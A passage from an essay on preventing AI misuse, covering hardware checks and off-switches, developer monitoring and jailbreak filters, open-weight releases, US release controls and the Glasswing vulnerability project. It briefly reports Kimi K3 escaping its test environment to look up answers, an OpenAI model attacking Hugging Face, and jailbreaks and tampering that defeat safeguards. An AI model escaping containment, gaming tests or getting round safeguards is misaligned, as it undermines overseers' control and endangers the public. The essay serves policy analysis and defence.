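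Andrew Dickson made the strongest criticism in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). A proof about symbols applies to the physical world only as far as the symbols describe the world correctly. Proving that a strand of DNA is harmless, for example, would require a far more detailed model of the human body than biologists have. Dickson also doubts that anyone could ship a product with a proof of its physical behaviour, because that behaviour depends on conditions wherever the product ends up, and people would have to keep inspecting those conditions.

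The gap between symbols and the world exists even in the memory example. In *Flipping Bits in Memory Without Accessing Them* (2014), Yoongu Kim and colleagues showed that a program can change memory it never writes to. Rapidly and repeatedly reading the same cells disturbs the charge in neighbouring cells. They found the fault in 110 of the 129 memory modules they tested. A program with a perfect proof that it writes only to cells 0 to 99 could still alter cells outside that range, because the proof assumes that memory cells do not affect one another.

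Dickson's argument is a stronger objection to Tegmark and Omohundro's plan than to Russell's. A rule like "harmless to humans" requires a model of nearly everything, while a rule about which data may leave a computer requires only a model of the computer. Engineers can correct a faulty model of a chip once they find the fault, as they have tried to do with memory, but a hostile AI system might find it first.

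### The rule nobody can write yet

The biggest difficulty is that nobody knows how to write a useful safety criterion that would prohibit only the systems that threaten human existence, as Russell conceded in his July 2023 testimony. In an interview with Handelsblatt (2026), he compared AI with aircraft, for which the basic requirement is fairly simple: a plane should not touch the ground unless the pilot wants it to. An AI system has so many uses that nobody can list all the ways it could do harm.

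That is why he turned to red lines. Self-copying is easier to define than safety, and a company that cannot show that its system won't copy itself arguably shouldn't be selling it. But the examples he gave Handelsblatt also include advising terrorists on biological weapons. Whether a paragraph about viruses counts as such advice depends on what it means and who is reading it, and neither is a property of the code. Russell also says that meeting these requirements would not make a system incapable of harm, so even a chip that enforced them perfectly could run a system that hurt people in some other way.

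Proofs are becoming much easier to produce. In 2023 Tegmark and Omohundro listed writing verified code and finding its proof as the two hard steps, and hoped that AI would soon take them over. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). The proof was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. After several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the day after its release, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

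Alpöge and Claude did not have to decide what to prove, however, because Bernhard Riemann had stated the conjecture in 1859. No equivalent statement exists for safe AI. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes "vericoding", in which a person writes the specification and an AI system returns both the program and the proof. If the person leaves something out, the AI system can return a correct proof that the program meets the wrong specification.

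### Old chips and cheaper training

Even with a good rule, a check built into new chips would not affect the chips people already own. If the world's total AI computing power doubled every year, the old chips would make up an eighth of the total three years after manufacturers switched to type-B chips. That would leave Dr. Evil far behind the leading companies, but his old chips would work as well as before, at least until they wore out.

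They would become more useful to him, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates the gain at about sixfold a year. At that rate, matching a model that took 10^26 arithmetic operations to train would take 10^26 / 6^3, or about 5 × 10^23, three years later. On chips that each manage 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a 100-day training run would shrink from about 29,000 chips to about 134. A government could hardly miss a data centre large enough for 29,000 chips, but 134 would fit in a few rooms.

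If the trend continued for two more years, four chips would be enough. By then a check on data-centre chips would miss much of the danger, and governments would have to extend it to ordinary computers, which are far more numerous. These figures are for training, and someone who copies an open-weight model needs only enough chips to run it.

How much this matters depends on what makes AI dangerous. If the main worry is a villain with the most capable system, type-B chips could help for a long time, since he would have to compete with companies that own far more computing power. If the worry is any system above some fixed level, such as one that can design a pandemic virus, falling costs will eventually make such a system possible on the old chips. Russell's comparison of uncontrolled AI with pandemic organisms suggests the second worry. In that case, the check would delay the danger, perhaps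 by several years, but not permanently prevent it.

### Breaking the check, or abusing it

A villain who cannot find an old chip might try to disable the check on a new one. Unlike most people who attack computers, he would own the machine, so he could open it and work on it for months. The forum post *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* lists tampering first among the unsolved technical problems.

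*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) compares two defences. The fastest to deploy would be a check in firmware, the built-in software that controls a chip, using security hardware that chips already have. But a skilled attacker might need to defeat only one component. The paper recommends scattering thousands of small security blocks through future chips, each of which would check for an up-to-date authorisation. *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, from the Washington think tank IFP, proposes a separate processor inside a tamper-proof enclosure. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest sensors that detect an intruder and erase the chip's secret keys, though they admit that attackers could trigger these deliberately to disable other people's machines. They list provable tamper detection as an unsolved problem.

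The people in charge of the check could also misuse it. Russell argues that proofs avoid this danger because no central authority has to approve each program. This is an advantage over signatures, since an official who disliked a company could refuse to sign its software but could not invalidate a valid proof. But somebody still has to choose the rule, and a government that could change it on every chip in the world could forbid private encryption or a rival country's software as easily as self-copying.

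*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* mentions one remedy, requiring cryptographic agreement from several parties before a chip may operate. If the parties were rival states, no single one could shut down the others' computers. But they might fail to agree on an urgent update after someone found a hole in the rule. A state that distrusted the arrangement would have a strong reason to make its own chips without the check, and unlike most kinds of Dr. Evil, it could afford to.

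### What chips can check in 2026

No AI chip on sale in December 2026 requires a proof of safety before running a model, and no country legally requires chips to do this. The nearest existing feature is remote attestation, in which a chip produces cryptographic evidence of what it is running. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, modern processors and some AI chips can already show that the expected model is loaded and that nobody has tampered with the code, if the user trusts the manufacturer. An inspector could use this to confirm that a company was running the model it had submitted for testing, but not that the model was safe. Doing these checks with cryptography alone, without special hardware, is still "egregiously expensive" for AI, according to IFP.

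American proposals for laws on chips have mostly concerned where chips are and who may use them. *Technical Innovations for AI Policy 2025*, a conference report, describes two ideas from Bill Foster, a member of the US House of Representatives. Advanced AI chips would have to verify their location, which would help to enforce export controls, and would need a licence that their owners had to renew periodically. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) adds that chips could limit how many other chips they connect to, which would make it harder to assemble a large cluster in secret. All of these measures would hinder Dr. Evil without requiring a definition of safe AI.

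Politicians have shown more interest in off switches. After an OpenAI model attacked Hugging Face, members of both parties in Congress introduced a bill that would let the Secretary of Homeland Security shut down AI models (Collins 2026, *Powerful AI systems can go rogue, behave in extremely dangerous ways*). Members of Britain's House of Lords have also called for a kill switch (Fadilpašić 2026, *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*). These proposals resemble Russell's termination code more than his type-B machine, because they would stop a system after it had started. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, objects that lawmakers have not made clear who would use the switch, what it would turn off and when.

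## Limiting access to powerful models and defending against the rest

As long as chips run whatever their owners load onto them, the simplest way to stop Dr. Evil from misusing a powerful AI model is to deny him access to it. Most of the strongest models run on computers that their developers control, and customers use them over the internet. The developers can therefore choose their customers, monitor what they do with the models and cut them off.

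### How developers screen their users

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind intends to prevent misuse of its models. The developer first tests whether a model can do serious harm, using tasks that stand in for real attacks. Only a model that passes needs special protection. The developer trains that model to refuse harmful requests, monitors its use with software that estimates how dangerous each exchange is, and may restrict the riskiest abilities to vetted users. It also limits how many employees can access the model's weights, because anyone who stole a copy could run it unmonitored.

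Testers then try to get past the defences. A real villain might work harder than they can, so the developer gives the testers advantages, such as a full description of the defences. The tests show how difficult it is to reach a dangerous ability, but Shah and colleagues concede that estimating overall risk from the results needs more research.

The plan defines misuse as harm that a user causes against the developer's wishes. It therefore depends on a developer who wants to prevent harm, and does nothing to stop one who is Dr. Evil or is willing to sell to him.

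Monitoring also catches many innocent people. Suppose one request in 10,000 is malicious, and a filter blocks 99 per cent of malicious requests but also 1 per cent of harmless ones. Out of a million requests, it would block 99 of the 100 malicious requests and 9,999 harmless ones.

Anthropic made this kind of trade-off in June 2026, when it released one model in two versions. Claude Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, went to a small number of organisations that defend software. Everyone else got Claude Fable 5, with filters that deliberately block many requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that blocking these extra requests makes it harder for a "jailbreak", a request worded to get past the safeguards, to obtain anything dangerous. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model immune to jailbreaks. Much of the burden of this filtering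 falls on defenders, because a request to find the flaws in a program looks much the same whether it comes from the program's owner or an attacker.

### What an open-weight release gives away

Vetting, monitoring and suspension all happen on the developer's computers, so none of them works on a copy that someone has downloaded. The copy keeps the model's training to refuse requests, but as Russell warned, the new owner can easily remove that training.

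Sometimes a model has few safeguards to remove. The Chinese company Moonshot released its open-weight model Kimi K3 in July 2026, and The Decoder (2026) reported that it scored close to Fable 5 on popular tests. The British and American governments' AI testing institutes found that it was much worse at hacking than the leading American models, but that it helped with attacks "without pushback".

A developer can leave dangerous material out of the training data, because an owner cannot switch on knowledge that a model never acquired. Moonshot did this with the next version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the released version solved 81 per cent of the tasks, compared with 90.5 per cent for a version also trained on material about cyberattacks and 33.3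 per cent for the earlier Kimi K3.

The filtering doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 per cent. But it reversed only about a sixth of the improvement since K3 (9.5 points out of 57.2). Much of the skill needed to exploit a flaw is ordinary programming skill, which is probably why so much of the ability survived. Shah and colleagues had warned that removing a dangerous ability from a model was technically difficult and might damage its useful ones.

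Moonshot also tested a rival open model, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, which solved 85.7 per cent. A Dr. Evil deterred by Moonshot's filtering could download that model instead, so filtering protects the public only if every developer of a leading open model does it.

Russell's fear that villains might lose control of their machines applies as much to models they download as to ones they build. In August, according to Constantin, Kimi K3 escaped from its closed test environment and looked up the answers online.

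### American control of releases in 2026

Governments can also review models before release. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary process in which developers give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before releasing it. The National Security Agency leads work on a classified test of hacking ability that determines which models qualify. Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) praises the focus on hacking because it is fairly easy to check whether a model can exploit a flaw, and much harder to agree on whether it could help someone make a biological weapon.

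The order ruled out compulsory licensing, but ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals, including those inside the United States, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The government had learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. It then trained a new filter that blocked the technique more than 99 per cent of the time, and the government lifted the controls on June 30.

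OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the review is now voluntary in name only. The administration reportedly finished the detailed rules in August but did not publish them, so outsiders cannot tell which models the rules cover, as Conner (2026) points out in *The Many Open Questions*.

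These events show that the American government can stop an American company very quickly, but that doing so does little about models from elsewhere. When Anthropic repeated the Amazon experiment with weaker models, all of them could write the same exploit code, including Kimi K2.7, an earlier Moonshot model. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but if it is right, the order denied foreigners something they could already get from China. Moonshot released Kimi K3 about two weeks after Fable 5 returned.

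The United States has some influence abroad because it can refuse to sell advanced chips. Constantin reports that in July the White House accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips. If the accusation is true, the ban did not stop Moonshot from building one of the strongest open models in the world. A voluntary review has even less influence because, as Just Security argues, it cannot bind a developer that is reckless, answers to a foreign adversary or later stops cooperating.

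### The case for open models

Customers who had built their work on Fable 5 lost access to it for nearly three weeks in June, while anyone running an open model on their own computers could keep using it. For a hospital or a foreign government, that is a serious reason to prefer open models. Researchers can also examine an open model without asking its maker's permission, and a small organisation can use one to check confidential code without sending the code to anyone.

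A political argument for open models is that nobody can take them away from the public. Another Just Security article on the June order warns that the government and a developer could keep a powerful model among a few "trusted partners" indefinitely. The Center for American Progress describes a hypothetical administration that gives its own party early access before an election and refuses the opposition. Russell included rogue nations among his villains, and restrictions that concentrate AI in a few hands are dangerous if a villain is among those few.

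Supporters of open models also ask how much a release adds to what attackers can already do. Anthropic proposes a similar standard for jailbreaks, treating one as less severe if existing tools, including weaker models, would have helped the attacker just as much. By that standard Kimi K3.1 Pro did little harm, since DeepSeek's model was better at hacking. But each release adds to what the public already has, which makes the next one look harmless. Open models' scores on Moonshot's test rose from 33 per cent to over 80 per cent in about three months, and a regulator who compared each new model only with the previous best might have found no single release worth stopping.

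The case for openness is therefore strong when society can recover from the worst thing a model could do, but much weaker when the model could help someone start a pandemic.

### Good AI against bad AI

If villains will get some dangerous models whatever governments do, other people need defences against those models. In the most ambitious proposal, which Russell attributes to Bostrom and others, beneficial superintelligent AI would detect and destroy any AI that is malicious or out of control. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) argues that the first project to build a superintelligent machine might get far enough ahead to suppress every rival.

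Russell agrees that people should use the tools they have, with as little effect on personal freedom as possible. But he imagines humans huddled in bunkers while superintelligences fight outside, and finds this "hardly reassuring" even if some of the machines are on our side.

Whether a defending AI system would have to fight a villain's depends on the size of its lead. A system that was years ahead might shut down the villain's project while it was still weak. To do so, the system would have to monitor computers all over the world, and whoever controlled it could dominate everyone else. If the lead were small, nobody would have that much power, but the battle Russell describes would be more likely.

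Yann LeCun, a prominent supporter of open models, is comfortable with many people having powerful AI. He compares defending against destructive systems to policing, arguing that anyone who builds one will face far more people who have better systems and want to stop them. He is probably right that the defenders would have more computing power. That helps most when they can see an attack coming and have time to respond, but much less if a single successful attack does permanent damage.

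In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for making society better able to withstand attacks and recover from them, rather than trying to keep AI from people who would misuse it. They think such restrictions will fail as AI becomes cheaper to build, and will meanwhile leave the world dependent on a few companies. They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, and doubt that a superintelligence will suddenly appear.

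One of their examples is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks people into giving away passwords. A model that writes a persuasive email cannot determine whether the sender is a marketer or a thief. An email provider can see where the message came from and where its links lead, so it is in a better position to block it. Blocking the email there also avoids the difficulty of writing a rule for chips to enforce, and it works even if the thief wrote the email himself.

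Resilience also helps against loss of control. Patching a server makes it harder to break into, both for criminals and for an AI system that has escaped human control. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is weakest for the catastrophic attacks that most worry Russell, because a society has to survive an attack before it can recover.

### Project Glasswing

In April 2026, Anthropic started Project Glasswing, a large-scale trial of one form of resilience. It gave selected companies and open-source projects access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with exceptional hacking ability, so that they could find and fix software flaws before attackers had a similar model.

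The model found flaws much faster than people could deal with them. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public count of the possible flaws its models have found in open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. By November 2 the count had reached 37,966. Outside security firms had checked 6,376 of them and confirmed 94 per cent of those. Anthropic had reported 5,087 to the people who maintain the software, and knew of patches for 629.

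VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is more critical. It counted only 217 flaws marked as fixed, just 15 of them since early September, while Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 new findings. Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that another 4,866 flaws were with maintainers.

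Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared the two counts. VulnCheck counted the flaws marked "fixed" in Anthropic's ledger, while Anthropic's 629 includes patches from maintainers who never replied to its report. Cornelißen also notes that VulnCheck sells data on software flaws. Neither count covers what partners such as Microsoft and Cisco fixed in their own products, so the project may have achieved a good deal that outsiders cannot measure. But even by Anthropic's count, maintainers had patched only about one in eight of the flaws it reported.

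People are the bottleneck, because somebody has to confirm that a flaw is real, write a patch and make sure that it breaks nothing else. Many maintainers are volunteers. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, found that 19 of 34 reports from Anthropic described no security flaw and six described minor ones. He had yet to assess the other nine.

Checking reports before sending them makes this easier. Wolf and Cochran (2026) describe in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* how GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects. Cornelißen's own, much smaller service reported 120 flaws after checking each one, and maintainers have fixed 80 per cent of them. Checking moves much of the work from the maintainers to the checkers. Anthropic had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 findings by October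 because it had too few human checkers, according to its *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026).

### When finding flaws faster helps the defender

A software flaw is dangerous from the moment an attacker finds it until users install a patch. AI has mostly shortened the search for flaws, which attackers and defenders both have to do. Defenders still have to get a patch written and installed, and publishing the patch can show attackers where the flaw was.

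Fixing only some of a program's flaws also protects it less than one might expect. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, any one of which would let an attacker in, and an attacker has a 5 per cent chance of finding each. His chance of finding at least one is 99.4 per cent (1 − 0.95^100). It falls to 92 per cent if the defender fixes half of them, and to 40 per cent if the defender fixes 90. Real attackers often need to exploit several flaws in sequence, which makes each fix worth more, but the defender still gains most from the last fixes.

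A head start therefore helps only if defenders finish most of the work before it ends. Glasswing began in April, and by late October Moonshot had an open model that solved 81 per cent of its hacking tasks. Moonshot says it is still behind the best closed models, but maintainers had not patched most of the flaws Anthropic reported to them.

Attackers do not seem to have benefited much so far. VulnCheck tracked 442 published software flaws that Anthropic was credited with finding, and found that attackers had exploited two, a smaller share than for software flaws in general. Either the flaws were of little use to attackers, as VulnCheck suspects, or maintainers fixed them in time.

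The defender's position should improve in the long run. A company can search its own code for flaws before releasing it, when no attacker has seen it, and each flaw it fixes is gone from every future copy. If AI can also write and test reliable patches, the limits on how fast people can do that work will matter less.

### Weapons and disease

Those advantages exist because the maker of a piece of software can change it and copy a patch to a billion machines at almost no cost. Nobody can patch the human body this way. Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine within days of the publication of the virus's genome in January 2020, but American regulators did not authorise it until December, because the company had to test it on people and learn to manufacture it in bulk. AI that designed a vaccine in an hour would have saved only those few days. To make a large difference, it would have to speed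 up the trials, manufacturing and delivery, and an engineered virus would keep spreading until people were vaccinated.

Some defences against disease do not depend on knowing the virus in advance. Cleaner indoor air, stocks of good masks and routine sewage testing would help against a natural pandemic as well as a deliberate one, so they are worth having even if Dr. Evil never releases a virus. But they are slow to build and cost money in every city that adopts them.

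Weapons are harder to defend against than software for a similar reason. A patch protects every computer that installs it, but a system that shoots down drones protects only the area around it. The attacker can choose the least protected target, so the defender has to buy enough equipment to protect every target.
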